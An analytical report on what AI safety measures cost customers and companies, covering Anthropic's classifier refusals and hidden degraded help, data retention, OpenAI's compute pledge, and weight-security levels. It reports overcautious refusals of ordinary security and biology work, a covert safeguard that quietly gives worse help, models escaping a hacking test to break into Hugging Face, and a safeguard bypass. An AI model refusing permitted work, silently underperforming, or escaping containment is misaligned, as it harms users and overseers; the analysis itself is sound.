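Short-run estimates probably understate how strongly customers react to a lasting drawback. Demirer and colleagues found that more than half of firms use only one model in a given month, and that most of the rest rely on one for over 90 per cent of their usage. Yet none of the ten most popular models on OpenRouter in December 2025 had existed in February. Customers seem to keep using the same model day to day and reconsider when a better one arrives. At that point, months of irritation with a supplier could influence them more than a small price difference.

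The cost of the classifiers is not visible in actual prices. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 in September 2026, it kept the basic price and charged 75 per cent less for rereading material that the model had already processed. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, this makes typical workloads about 25 per cent cheaper. Half a cent per dollar for classifiers would be a fiftieth of that saving.

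### Answers from a weaker model

Refusals became a much bigger problem for customers in June 2026, when Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, the most capable model it had offered to the public. Its classifiers screen for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competing one. When a classifier flags a request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, and the user gets a notice. Anthropic said this happened in less than 5 per cent of sessions on average, and admitted that the safeguards were stricter than ideal.

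A session can contain many queries, so 5 per cent of sessions isn't directly comparable with the 0.05 per cent of queries in January. But most of the increase probably comes from a change in what the classifiers cover. Anthropic had a cheaper and more accurate tool, and used it to block far more requests. The January system guarded against help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, while Fable's classifiers caught most requests about biology and chemistry of any kind.

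Some customers also lose much more than the average. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that in Artificial Analysis's tests, Fable fell back to Opus on about 8 per cent of tasks, mostly science questions. In Vals AI's tests, it refused nearly 100 per cent of questions on biology and cybersecurity. Suppose an answer from Fable is worth $10 to a customer and one from Opus is worth $8. A customer who gets Opus 5 per cent of the time loses 1 per cent of the value on average. A virologist who gets it every time loses 20 per cent and has no reason to pay extra for Fable.

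Security professionals were among the first to complain. Valentina Palmiotti, head of offensive research at IBM's X-Force, wrote that Fable rejected even "innocuous tasks like reading a blog post", SC Media reported. Matt Suiche, another security veteran, said that asking it to "write secure code" set off the safeguards. Both wanted to use the model to make software safer, so some of the harm from these refusals may eventually reach the people who use that software.

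Anthropic could have spread the burden of its biology safeguards more evenly by delaying the launch of Fable 5. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company deliberately launched with almost all biology queries blocked, because refining the classifiers first would have delayed the model by weeks or months. During a delay, every customer would have gone without a better model, and shareholders would have lost sales. Broad blocking put nearly all of the burden on biologists, who were a small part of the market. It probably caused less total loss than a delay would have, but biologists had no say in the decision.

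Safeguards can also lower a model's test scores. Fable 5.1 is the same model as Claude Mythos 5.1, which has looser safeguards and which Anthropic offers only to vetted users. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, Anthropic reports 60.9 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and 55.8 per cent for Fable 5.1. The public therefore gets a version that scores about 5 points lower, although it still beats the other models in the company's comparison on that test. The effect of safeguards can rarely be measured this directly, because few developers sell the same model with and without them.

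Refusals have since become less common, though not steadily. At the end of June Anthropic added a classifier that flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. In August it rewrote the rules behind its biology classifier and retrained it, which cut fallbacks on biology by about 85 per cent, mainly on everyday health and educational questions. The remaining biology fallbacks also became less of a problem for users, because they now went to the newer Opus 5. In September the company said that users of Claude Code, its programming tool, would see about 60 per cent fewer interruptions from the cybersecurity safeguards.

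Only part of that last improvement comes from better classifiers. Anthropic also let Fable 5.1 search for software vulnerabilities, which Fable 5 was not supposed to do. A developer can always reduce refusals by permitting more, but if it misjudges the danger, the burden shifts from customers to potential victims. The biology update looks closer to a real gain in accuracy, since requests to Fable about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to Opus.

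Despite complaints, Anthropic chose a wider safety margin in cybersecurity for Fable 5.1 because the new model is more capable, according to its system card (Anthropic's report on the model's safety tests). The safeguards produce fewer false alarms than Fable 5's did at launch, but they are still more likely to trigger than Opus 5's. Each more capable model seems to increase the burden on customers again until better classifiers reduce it.

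Another of Fable 5's safeguards was invisible to users. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Ready, 2026) quotes the June system card, which said that Anthropic would make Fable less effective at helping to develop frontier language models, without telling the user or switching to another model. Anthropic expected this to affect 0.03 per cent of developers. Ready, who trains small ranking models for his own travel app, objects that ordinary software companies increasingly do work that resembles AI research. If Claude gives him bad advice, he cannot tell whether the model made a mistake or the hidden safeguard was active.

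I find his argument stronger than the 0.03 per cent suggests.

Hiding a fallback instead of announcing it extends the harm from the users it affects to everyone who can't rule out being affected. The safeguard also protects Anthropic's business, since its terms already forbid customers from using Claude to build competing models.

### Access by application

Anthropic's most restrictive safeguard was to keep a model from the public. In April 2026 it released Claude Mythos Preview only to a limited group of cyber defenders and providers of critical software, through a programme called Project Glasswing. This was meant to let them find and fix weaknesses before attackers had a similar tool. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) notes that a public version, Fable 5, followed less than three months later.

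Anthropic charged $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and described this as less than half the price of Mythos Preview. The Preview's list price must therefore have been above $20 for input and $100 for output, though the partners may have paid less through discounts or free credits. Other customers had to wait for access, and people who use the software that the partners repaired benefited without paying.

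Anthropic also gave up sales. If a public release would have raised its revenue by 10 per cent, waiting two months cost it almost $800 million in sales at the second-quarter rate. The loss was probably smaller, because the company might not have had enough chips to serve everyone. Even in June, it planned to include Fable 5 in subscriptions for only two weeks, then charge for it separately until it had more capacity. A company short of compute gives up less by restricting a model, so Glasswing is weaker evidence of willingness to sacrifice revenue than it first appears.

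On 12 June, days after the launch, the American government applied export controls to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off everybody. Fable came back on 1 July. With a working check, Anthropic could have kept serving its American customers, but it would have had to collect identity documents from all of them first.

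The government acted after Amazon researchers reported a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic found that weaker models could produce the same results and regarded the case as minor, but it still trained the extra classifier, which gave programmers more false alarms. Because a weakness that alarms the government can now cost a developer weeks of sales, even a company with no concern for strangers would have a reason to block too much rather than too little.

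Anthropic bore some of the cost of the safeguards itself. In the month before the launch, it moved staff from other teams to double the number of researchers and engineers working on the safeguards. The projects they left presumably slowed down, though customers would not see this as a charge for safety.

Anthropic now vets some professionals so that they can use model capabilities its safeguards would otherwise block. Its Cyber Verification Program offers certain models with looser safeguards for defensive security work, and Anthropic plans to add Mythos-class models. The Life Sciences Verification Program offers biologists looser safeguards too, including on Mythos 5.1. Applicants have to complete paperwork, wait and give up some privacy, and Anthropic pays the people who check them. The American government helped to develop the biology programme, so taxpayers probably contribute a little.

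In principle, granting access by application is more efficient than a blunt classifier. A hospital laboratory spends some hours on an application and then gets useful answers, while the public stays protected. But applying takes roughly the same effort for everyone, so it is a greater burden on a lone researcher than on a drug company with a compliance department. In September 2026 Mythos 5.1 was also available only to organisations in the United States, so a vaccine researcher in Nairobi could not get access by applying.

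### Thirty days of conversations

With Fable 5, Anthropic also began requiring 30 days of data storage for Fable, Mythos and later models of similar ability. The rule applied even to the many business customers who had zero data retention agreements, under which Anthropic deleted their conversations at once. The company promised not to train models on the stored data and to log every time a person looked at it.

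The safety argument for retaining data is fairly strong. A skilled attacker can split a job across many sessions and accounts so that no single conversation looks dangerous. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* argues that a system that checks each exchange and immediately deletes it cannot detect such patterns. Stored traffic also helps reveal when someone is using a customer's stolen password, which benefits the customer directly.

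Storage costs almost nothing. A million tokens of English text take up about 4 megabytes, and at 2 cents per gigabyte a month, keeping them for 30 days costs less than a hundredth of a cent. The main expense was legal and administrative. A bank that lets a new supplier hold its data may have to notify its own customers, rewrite contracts and carry out audits, and some rules limit who may see privileged legal documents or reports on drug safety. For such firms, the retention rule could make Fable unusable.

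Customers pushed back against the data retention requirement, and within three months Anthropic had dropped it. Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, describes the change as a response to this pressure and notes that OpenAI had already adopted zero data retention. The requirement therefore put Anthropic at a disadvantage, because a bank that disliked it could get both privacy and a frontier model from a competitor.

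Anthropic's replacement, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, moves the data and some of the work to the customer. Conversations can stay in the customer's cloud account, under the customer's encryption keys, while Anthropic's automated systems look for signs of misuse. If those systems find any, the customer's staff investigate. Anthropic charges nothing for this, but the cloud provider bills the customer for storing and moving the data. The larger expense is likely to be the staff's time, which Anthropic would otherwise pay for.

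This division of labour works better against some threats than others. A bank has good reason to investigate a stolen password or a rogue employee, but less reason to report that its own management is misusing the model, and no Anthropic employee has to look at the evidence. Theft is probably the more realistic danger for the large, regulated companies that asked for the system, so losing independent review may be a reasonable trade-off for getting them to accept monitoring at all.

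The transition is harder to defend. Anthropic announced the system in September and planned to introduce it in phases during the autumn. Until it was ready, eligible customers could use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with zero data retention. Anthropic says effective detection requires stored data, so it gave up part of a safeguard for those customers before it had a replacement. Other people could be harmed if someone misused one of those accounts in the meantime.

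Customers without such an exemption still face the old rule. According to Anthropic's *Turn on data retention for a Workspace*, models such as Fable 5.1 require 30-day data retention unless the company has expressly authorised an exception. Anthropic designed the new system with more than 100 customers, including every American bank that regulators consider important to the global financial system. A small software firm had no comparable influence, and it still gives up privacy unless it also qualifies for an exemption.

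### What customers left over, and what they would pay for

Data retention is the safeguard most likely to have driven business away. It shut some customers out, a competitor offered an alternative, and Anthropic quickly backed down. Mowshowitz also lists unease about retention as one possible reason for the company's weak third quarter. But nobody has published how many customers left or stayed away because of it, and the slump could also be because Anthropic's models were weaker than OpenAI's.

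The evidence on refusals is thinner. Joseph Perla, the founder of a company that routes requests between models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions (*Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026). He is well placed to see customers switch models, but his business depends on customers who want more than one supplier. Anthropic addressed price, data retention and refusals in the same September release, which suggests that it considered all three commercial problems. Because the changes came together, it is almost impossible to tell which of them kept a customer.

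By contrast, customers had little reason to object to the compute used to run classifiers. Engineering improvements had made it cheap before Fable arrived, without reducing protection. This fits the hypothesis that cheap measures last. The retention rule fits as the opposite case, since it was expensive for the most important customers and a rival did without it.

Buyers pay for security when it protects them. Companies that helped design Enterprise Frontier Safeguards praised the control it gives them over their own data, and one said it could now use AI in sensitive parts of its business. Anthropic chose which statements to publish, but firms that adopt the system will also spend money on storage and staff. They will mainly be paying to keep their data out of Anthropic's hands, which is little evidence of what they would pay to prevent an attack on somebody else.

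Fable and Mythos come closer to testing that. In June Anthropic sold the same underlying model at the same price with strict safeguards, as Fable, and with looser ones, as Mythos. If customers valued the protection of strangers enough to pay for it, some who qualified for Mythos might have preferred Fable. Instead, the professionals most affected by the strict safeguards apply for Mythos and accept vetting to avoid them. Their choice is reasonable, since they know they are not planning an attack and the safeguards only get in their way.

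## OpenAI's 20 percent compute pledge and money from consumer products

Customers seem to pay little to protect strangers, so a developer that wants to protect them has to take resources from its own research or use the surplus from another product. In 2023 OpenAI promised to take them from its research when it pledged a large amount of compute to one kind of safety research. It also runs ChatGPT, which is popular enough that it might seem able to provide a surplus.

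### The pledge

On 5 July 2023 OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), the company set a goal of solving the problem within four years and pledged "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to the effort. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, led the team.

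The team's plan needed a lot of compute. The team wanted to build an AI system that could do alignment research roughly as well as a person, and then run that system on a vast scale. To test its methods, it would deliberately train misaligned models and check whether its tools detected the misalignment.

OpenAI did not explain how it would count the 20 per cent. One person familiar with the team told the journalist Jeremy Kahn that the pledge might have meant 20 per cent in each of the four years, or 5 per cent a year. It could even have meant 1 or 2 per cent for three years and the bulk of the compute in the fourth.

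### What the team received

*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites about half a dozen people who say the team never received anything close to the promised amount. It got a much smaller allocation from OpenAI's ordinary compute budget, which the company reassesses every quarter. The team could ask for more between budget meetings, but OpenAI's leaders routinely refused. It still published experiments in December 2023 in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, but the shortage held back its more ambitious ideas.

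Kahn's sources disagree about when the team's shortage of chips began. Five say it got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever and other board members fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, and a staff revolt brought him back. Sutskever never returned to work, and the team lost the only member with enough influence to win arguments over chips. Another source says the shortage existed from the start. Both accounts could be true, but the second is stronger evidence against the idea that a leader's convictions can protect a safety budget, because Sutskever was still chief scientist and a board member at that time.

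Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024 and Leike resigned days later, writing that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled for compute. OpenAI then disbanded the team and reassigned its roughly 25 remaining members. Fortune (2024), citing Bloomberg, reported that their work would become part of OpenAI's broader research.

Most of this evidence is anonymous, and people who leave after losing an internal argument may describe it unfairly. But Leike complained about compute under his own name, and the others had a reason to stay silent, because under OpenAI's exit agreements former staff could lose their vested shares if they criticised the company. Altman said he had not known about the clause and that OpenAI had never enforced it.

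### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, thanked Leike publicly and described an approach that relied more on testing models under development and less on theoretical work about future ones. In July 2024 members of the U.S. Senate (2024) asked OpenAI whether it would honour the commitment. The company replied that it had always intended the compute for safety efforts across the company, not for one team, and that it was still upholding the pledge. Altman repeated the promise of "at least 20% of the computing resources" for company-wide safety efforts in a post that NDTV reproduced.

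OpenAI has a point about the team, since its original announcement called Superalignment its main bet but expected many teams to contribute. But OpenAI also specified that the compute was for aligning superintelligence, and it described the new team's work as an addition to its existing work on making products like ChatGPT safe. Under the 2024 version, a filter that stops ChatGPT from giving dangerous advice could count towards the 20 per cent. OpenAI could therefore meet the new promise while doing very little of the research it originally described.

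The four years end in July 2027, so nobody can yet show that OpenAI has broken the literal pledge. People outside the company also can't confirm that OpenAI is keeping it. ConductAtlas, a site that analyses companies' published policies, notes that another OpenAI statement of the commitment doesn't define how to measure the compute or verify it.

### A fixed amount in a growing company

The words "secured to date" also made the pledge much smaller than it sounds, because they limited it to 20 per cent of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, and the company has added much more since. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates OpenAI's compute in units of one Nvidia H100, a common AI chip. If OpenAI had secured 100,000 of these by July 2023, which is Epoch AI's estimate for the end of that year, the pledge would have given alignment research 20,000 of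 them for four years.

| End of year | OpenAI's compute (H100 equivalents) | 20,000 chips as a share |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 100,000 | 20% |
| 2024 | 400,000 | 5% |
| 2025 | 1,700,000 | 1.2% |
| 2026, if compute quadruples again | 6,800,000 | 0.3% |

The true amount may be larger, because the compute OpenAI had "secured" could include chips under contract that had not yet arrived. But even a pledge five times as large would be only 1.5 per cent of the company's compute at the end of 2026.

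Waiting would let OpenAI meet the pledge with an even smaller share of its compute. Running 20,000 chips for four years takes as much compute as running 80,000 for one. If OpenAI had done nothing until the final year, it could still keep the whole promise with about 1.2 per cent of its compute that year. Alignment researchers would receive the promised amount, but too late to find out in 2024 which of their ideas worked.

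If a company promised a share of all its compute, the amount would instead grow with the company. Anthropic's 6 per cent estimate is a share of its current research compute, and Gan cites a proposal for a minimum share.

The dollar cost of OpenAI's pledge is now small. Epoch AI cites reports that the company spent $16 billion on cloud compute in 2025. Dividing that by the average of its compute at the start and end of the year gives about $15,000 per chip, so 20,000 chips would cost about $300 million a year. In the first year, however, the pledge would have taken up to a fifth of the chips that OpenAI needed for everything else. The refusals therefore came when keeping the promise would have taken the largest share of chips from capability research and product launches. This fits the hypothesis that companies tend to drop costly measures when rivals don't match them, although the fall of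 the team's main defender explains the outcome about as well.

### A test for cross-subsidies

If taking chips from other researchers causes such conflict, a profitable consumer product might be a better source of money. In 1975, the economist Gerald Faulhaber set out the standard test for a cross-subsidy. It first requires working out the product's incremental cost, which is the cost that would vanish if the company dropped the product and kept everything else. A product can subsidise something else only if its revenue exceeds its incremental cost.

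Suppose a chatbot brings in $100 and closing it would save $70 in chips, customer support and marketing. It then contributes $30 to the rest of the company, which could help pay for safety research. If closing it would save $110, the company has to cover the $10 shortfall with money from elsewhere. The cost of training the underlying model doesn't count as a saving if the company would still train it for business customers.

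A contribution of 30 does not mean that the chatbot's users are overpaying. In Faulhaber's framework, that also depends on what it would cost to provide the chatbot alone. If a company that made only the chatbot would have to spend 130, including the cost of the model, users who pay 100 benefit from sharing the model with others.

### Does ChatGPT pass?

OpenAI had revenue of about $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Its adjusted operating loss was $10.9 billion, up from $10.1 billion in the second quarter (Landymore, *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*, 2026), so its adjusted costs were about $20.9 billion. The adjusted loss excludes $2.6 billion in stock-based pay, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), which relays *The Wall Street Journal*.

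The loss per dollar of revenue fell from $1.50 in the second quarter to $1.09 in the third. The reported audited figures in *Anthropic, Adding It Up* (capefearadvisors) imply a loss of about $1.60 per dollar for 2025 as a whole, though they are based on a different measure of profit.

ChatGPT can help cover OpenAI's other costs even if the company loses money overall, so it needs its own calculation, but OpenAI doesn't publish separate accounts for it. 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收首次达到100亿美元* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that OpenAI has over 100 million paying users and that consumers and businesses each provide about half of its $10 billion in quarterly revenue. Consumer products therefore bring in about $5 billion a quarter. Advertising, which OpenAI introduced to ChatGPT in February, was on course in August to earn $1 billion a year, or about $250 million a quarter.

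Paying users probably cover the cost of serving them. Fortune (2025), citing The Information, put OpenAI's "compute margin", the share of revenue left after the cost of running models for paying users, at 70 per cent in October 2025. If that margin still holds and is the same for consumers and businesses, consumer products leave OpenAI $3.5 billion a quarter to pay for free users, marketing, support and the engineers who maintain the app.

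Free users could easily use up most of this. According to Epoch AI, Brockman testified that OpenAI would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, an average of $12.5 billion a quarter. At a 70 per cent margin, serving paying users takes about $3 billion a quarter, which leaves $9.5 billion for free users and research. If free users account for more than about 37 per cent of that $9.5 billion, consumer products fail the test even before marketing costs.

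The margin is also more than a year old, and The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) mentions aggressive price cuts since then. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found that OpenAI barely broke even after salaries and marketing, excluding research costs, during the four months when GPT-5 was its main model. After paying Microsoft a share of revenue, OpenAI probably lost money.

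The answer also depends on how long OpenAI has to adjust. If it closed ChatGPT tomorrow, it would still owe rent on many of the chips, so it would save little and the product would pass the test. Over a few years it could let those leases expire, which would make the test much harder to pass. Closing ChatGPT might also lose OpenAI some business customers who first tried it at home, which counts in the product's favour.

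### Investors pay for the next dollar

ChatGPT may well contribute something, but not enough. Even if free users cost nothing, the $3.5 billion is already counted in OpenAI's $10.9 billion loss. If OpenAI spends another dollar on safety and cuts nothing else, the loss grows by a dollar, which investors have to cover.

For now, OpenAI can easily cover its losses by raising money from investors. The Straits Times reports that it is doing so at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. At that price, it could cover a quarterly loss of $10.9 billion by selling less than 1 per cent of the company, assuming the loss were all cash. If the valuation fell by 75 per cent, covering the same loss would take about 3.5 per cent of the company each quarter, and investors would scrutinise research that brings in no sales much more closely. OpenAI has also delayed any stock market listing until 2027, so it will depend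 on private investors for longer.

OpenAI's newest large safety cost follows this pattern. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and code. OpenAI then expanded the automated monitoring of its own research. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that the company will not pass this cost on to customers. Since OpenAI doesn't expect to make a profit until at least 2030, shareholders will pay for the monitoring unless OpenAI runs it on chips taken from other research.

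### Google's advertising

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, has a much richer source of money than OpenAI, because Google's advertising business earns large profits and ChatGPT may not earn any. Google presumably already charges advertisers the most profitable price, so the cost of DeepMind's safety research probably falls on the shareholders of Alphabet, Google's parent company, and not on advertisers.

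Alphabet's annual reports give separate profits for Google's consumer services, which include search and YouTube, and for its cloud business, but not for DeepMind. They list the shared cost of developing general AI models, along with some head-office costs, as expenses not assigned to any of its businesses. Outsiders can therefore see the profit from advertising but not how much of it reaches DeepMind or its safety teams.

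Heavy investment in data centres is using up spare cash. Epoch AI wrote in May 2026 that capital spending was consuming most of the operating profits of the large cloud companies leading the construction boom, and was growing by about 70 per cent a year. If a company earns an operating profit of 100 and spends 60 on data centres, that growth would bring its spending to 102 the next year. Its profits can still look healthy after the cash is spent, because accountants spread the cost of a data centre over several years.

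Safety research is cheap next to a data centre, so Alphabet could afford it even with far less money to spare. Chips may limit the research more than money does. Epoch AI estimates that Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, around 5 million H100 equivalents, but that DeepMind used slightly less than half of it. Google also needs chips for its cloud customers and for the systems that choose advertisements and videos. A safety experiment at DeepMind may therefore compete for chips with cloud customers as well as with the next Gemini model.

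### Money from ownership

A third source of money is the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI. Its funding depends on owning shares instead of selling products, and it kept about 26 per cent of the company when OpenAI restructured in October 2025. OpenAI announced at the time that the Foundation would commit $25 billion to health and "AI resilience", which means technical work to protect society from the risks of AI.

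At a valuation of $1.25 trillion, $25 billion is 2 per cent of OpenAI. If the Foundation sold shares to raise it, OpenAI's research budget would not shrink and other shareholders would lose little, but the Foundation would have less money for other uses. The Foundation's wealth also depends on the same share price that lets OpenAI fund its losses. A crash in that price that put pressure on the company's safety budgets would also leave the Foundation with less to give.

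Grants also can't replace safety work inside a developer, because even a well-funded university team can't study a model that the developer hasn't released to it. OpenAI has given money to The Alignment Project, a fund for independent research. When it announced the grant, it argued that companies like itself are in a unique position to do research that needs frontier models and a lot of compute.

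### Cuts that outsiders cannot see

Funding from a parent company or another product protects safety research from a drop in AI sales. If Gemini lost customers to Claude, Google could keep paying DeepMind's safety researchers out of advertising revenue, and the researchers would not have to show that customers wanted their work. The protection is weaker if chatbots draw people away from Google's search engine, because competition in AI would also reduce advertising profits.

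The same arrangement lets a few managers cut the money without anyone outside noticing. When Anthropic imposed its data retention rule, customers saw it in their contracts and complained. But OpenAI's leaders refused the Superalignment team's requests in internal meetings, and the public learned the details only after the team was gone. Money from investors doesn't solve this problem, because OpenAI's investors had no published figure to check either.

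There is still no such figure. Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's safety and security committee, testified at a trial in May 2026 that about 200 people work on safety there (*About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI*, 2026). He counted several groups, including those that build guardrails and write the rules for how models should behave, and said that other teams had taken over some of Superalignment's research. That would be 4 per cent of a workforce of 5,000. Three months earlier, OpenAI had also disbanded its mission alignment team and given the members other roles (Ropek, *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team*, 2026). Such moves may not reduce safety work, but they make it harder for outsiders to follow.

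OpenAI has disclosed more about monitoring. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts the compute used for monitoring at roughly 20 per cent of the compute used to run the monitored models. This figure is unrelated to the 20 per cent pledge of 2023. If the monitored work took up a tenth of OpenAI's compute, monitoring would add 2 per cent to the total, but the company hasn't said how much it monitors. Google hasn't published the share of DeepMind's compute or staff devoted to safety.

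OpenAI also paused one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks in the summer of 2026 and put its largest planned run on hold. It later restricted work on Astra, a model with strong hacking abilities, to more secure systems. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in the week after the restriction, compute for Astra-class models fell by 59 per cent in the training work it analysed, but total use hardly changed because researchers moved so much of it to other models. The main drawback was therefore the delay to Astra.

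OpenAI alone accepted the cost of slowing down. Days earlier, Anthropic had argued that its own safeguards made a slowdown unnecessary, and no customer had asked for one. OpenAI had refused chips to 25 alignment researchers in 2023 and 2024, but it delayed its most important models after its systems broke into another company. It more likely did so because it feared another accident than because of a change in who was paying, since investors were covering its losses in both cases. Andrew Freedman of the AI safety group Fathom told Axios that the effort looked genuine, but that how long it lasted would depend partly on market pressure.

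## Protecting model weights from foreign states

The main burden on OpenAI of moving Astra to more secure systems was a delay. Stopping a foreign intelligence service from copying a model's weights is a much larger undertaking, because a company has to arrange special buildings, chips and vetted staff years before it knows whether it will need them.

### Five levels of attacker

The usual scale for weight security comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research organisation RAND. The scale has five levels, each defined by the strongest attacker that a system can probably stop. RAND interviewed 32 experts for the report, including 14 senior staff of frontier developers.

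| Level | Attacker the system can probably stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and rogue insiders |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by the leading state-level hackers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable of them |

RAND concentrated on weights for two reasons. A thief who has them can use the model without safeguards or monitoring, and pays only to run it, not to train it. Weights are also easier to guard than ideas, because an engineer can memorize a model's design but not the terabytes of weights in a frontier model.

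Moving from SL3 to SL5 means defending against a government that has made the theft a priority, rather than a criminal gang. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) compares such an operation to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. These attackers may know software flaws that nobody else has found, tamper with equipment before delivery, or read secrets from the radio waves that chips give off. A company preparing for SL5 has to assume that any single machine, supplier or employee may be compromised.

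Some of RAND's experts thought SL3 measures would stop anyone, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder a leading state's top-priority operation.

### Buildings, chips and staff

The first version of the SL5 Standard, from March 2026, covers the measures that take longest to prepare. The SL5 Task Force, the non-profit behind it, wants frontier developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to do so. They can do that only if these measures are ready beforehand.

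The buildings resemble the rooms where American agencies handle secret intelligence. Walls, floor and ceiling form one unbroken barrier, usually without windows. Shielding blocks radio signals, and dedicated power equipment stops outsiders from inferring the machines' activity from the electricity supply. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a report by the think tank IAPS that draws on 21 experts, notes that security features are simpler and cheaper to include at the start than to add to a finished data centre. Developers are building at record speed, and every site they open without shielding adds to the eventual cost of security.

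The protected network has no connection to the internet. The weights sit in a further enclosure inside it, with a physical limit on how fast data can leave. At a limit of 10 kilobytes a second, copying out a 2-terabyte model would take more than six years. But that limit also allows only about 2,500 tokens of text a second, enough to write perhaps 50 answers at once. That might be enough for a research team, but not for a service with millions of customers. Thiergart and colleagues mainly have in mind a developer whose models are close to doing AI research by themselves, because much of the value of such models comes from work inside the company.

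A data center that only runs finished models is easier to secure than one that trains them. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) concludes that SL5 inference sites can be built today with proven technology. These sites would have few outside connections, fixed software and restricted physical access, so RAND recommends them for national security and emergency response. It also recommends pilot projects.

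SL5 also needs better chips. A chip should prevent its host computer from accessing its memory, encrypt what it sends to other chips and run only authorised code. Nvidia's Blackwell chips still depend on the host's processor for some of these protections. Such features take years to develop and have to be in the design before production starts, so an AI developer must persuade its chip supplier early on to include them. If Nvidia built them into every chip, all its customers would probably pay for them, including rivals of the developer that had not asked.

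The standard sorts staff into five tiers. Everyone fills in a long disclosure form similar to the one for American security clearances. People in the top tier also go through interviews, and the company screens them again every 13 months. Only they may enter the protected area without an escort, and two authorised people must be present at all times. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether private vetting can ever be thorough enough, or whether companies will need the government's help.

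The walls, the chip design and the vetting system are fixed costs, and a developer can recover little of the money if the threat never appears.

### What it might cost

Published cost estimates are few and rough. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Sella Nevo, the first author of RAND's 2024 report, expects full-scale SL5 facilities to need "tens of billions in funding", but gives no breakdown. That estimate is for a national programme rather than a single company. There appear to be no public figures for what one company would pay to reach SL4 or SL5, or for what any frontier developer spends on weight security today.

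If "tens of billions" means $30 billion, it is about 4 to 5 per cent of what Anthropic alone plans to spend on compute. That is a large sum, but not an impossible one for the industry.

Delay could cost as much as construction. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank, estimates that opening a 100-megawatt American data centre a year late costs more than $500 million over its lifetime. The estimate covers delay for any reason, including slow permits and grid connections. If the loss is proportional to the site's capacity and the length of the delay, a security review that delayed a 1,000-megawatt site by three months would cost about $1.25 billion.

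Security measures can also interrupt a data centre that is already running. FAI's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* notes that lost compute time complicates decisions about how to contain an attack. Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing capacity, so shutting that capacity down for one day to look for an intruder would waste about $40 million in rent, whether or not there was one.

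In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, Brundage thinks security burdens companies more by slowing research and product launches than by requiring spending on staff and equipment. Restricting access to the weights limits how many employees can contribute, and secrecy between teams means fewer people look at each problem. He gives a 50 per cent slowdown as an example of what no company could accept, though he thinks most individual measures would slow work far less. Nobody seems to have measured the actual slowdown.

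Even a small slowdown matters in a close race, and Brundage wrote that no company led its closest competitor by more than a few months. A company that works 10 per cent more slowly for a year ends up about five weeks behind where it would have been, and one that works 50 per cent more slowly ends up six months behind.

### Where companies stand

In a May 2025 talk, Lisa Thiergart, who co-leads the SL5 Task Force, estimated that most frontier developers were somewhere between finishing SL2 and being solidly at SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4 and some much further behind (Thiergart 2025, *Security*). She noted that companies do not state their levels publicly.

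*Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay, rates frontier companies as broadly at SL3 but says some of Anthropic's measures are closer to SL4. For example, Anthropic lets only approved programs run on certain systems and limits how much data can leave them, although it enforces that limit in the network and SL4 requires enforcement in hardware.

The same essay lists several lapses at Anthropic in the spring of 2026. Unauthorised users reached Mythos Preview through a contractor's access on the day that Project Glasswing began. A misconfigured website had already revealed the model's existence, and Anthropic had accidentally exposed the source code of Claude Code. No weights were stolen in these incidents, but all of them were possible without a foreign state's involvement.

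### Why a company spends too little

A company whose weights are stolen still has its own copy and can go on selling the model, so it may lose little unless the thief becomes a competitor or customers find out. Nevo gives the example of a foreign state that plants a hidden flaw in an AI system to exploit in wartime. The flaw would not hurt the company's profits in peacetime, so the company has little financial reason to look for it.

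Breaches can also stay secret. According to IAPS, OpenAI did not notify the authorities after a significant breach in 2023 because it believed the hacker had acted alone. Secrecy protects a company's reputation, so the company has less to lose from poor security.

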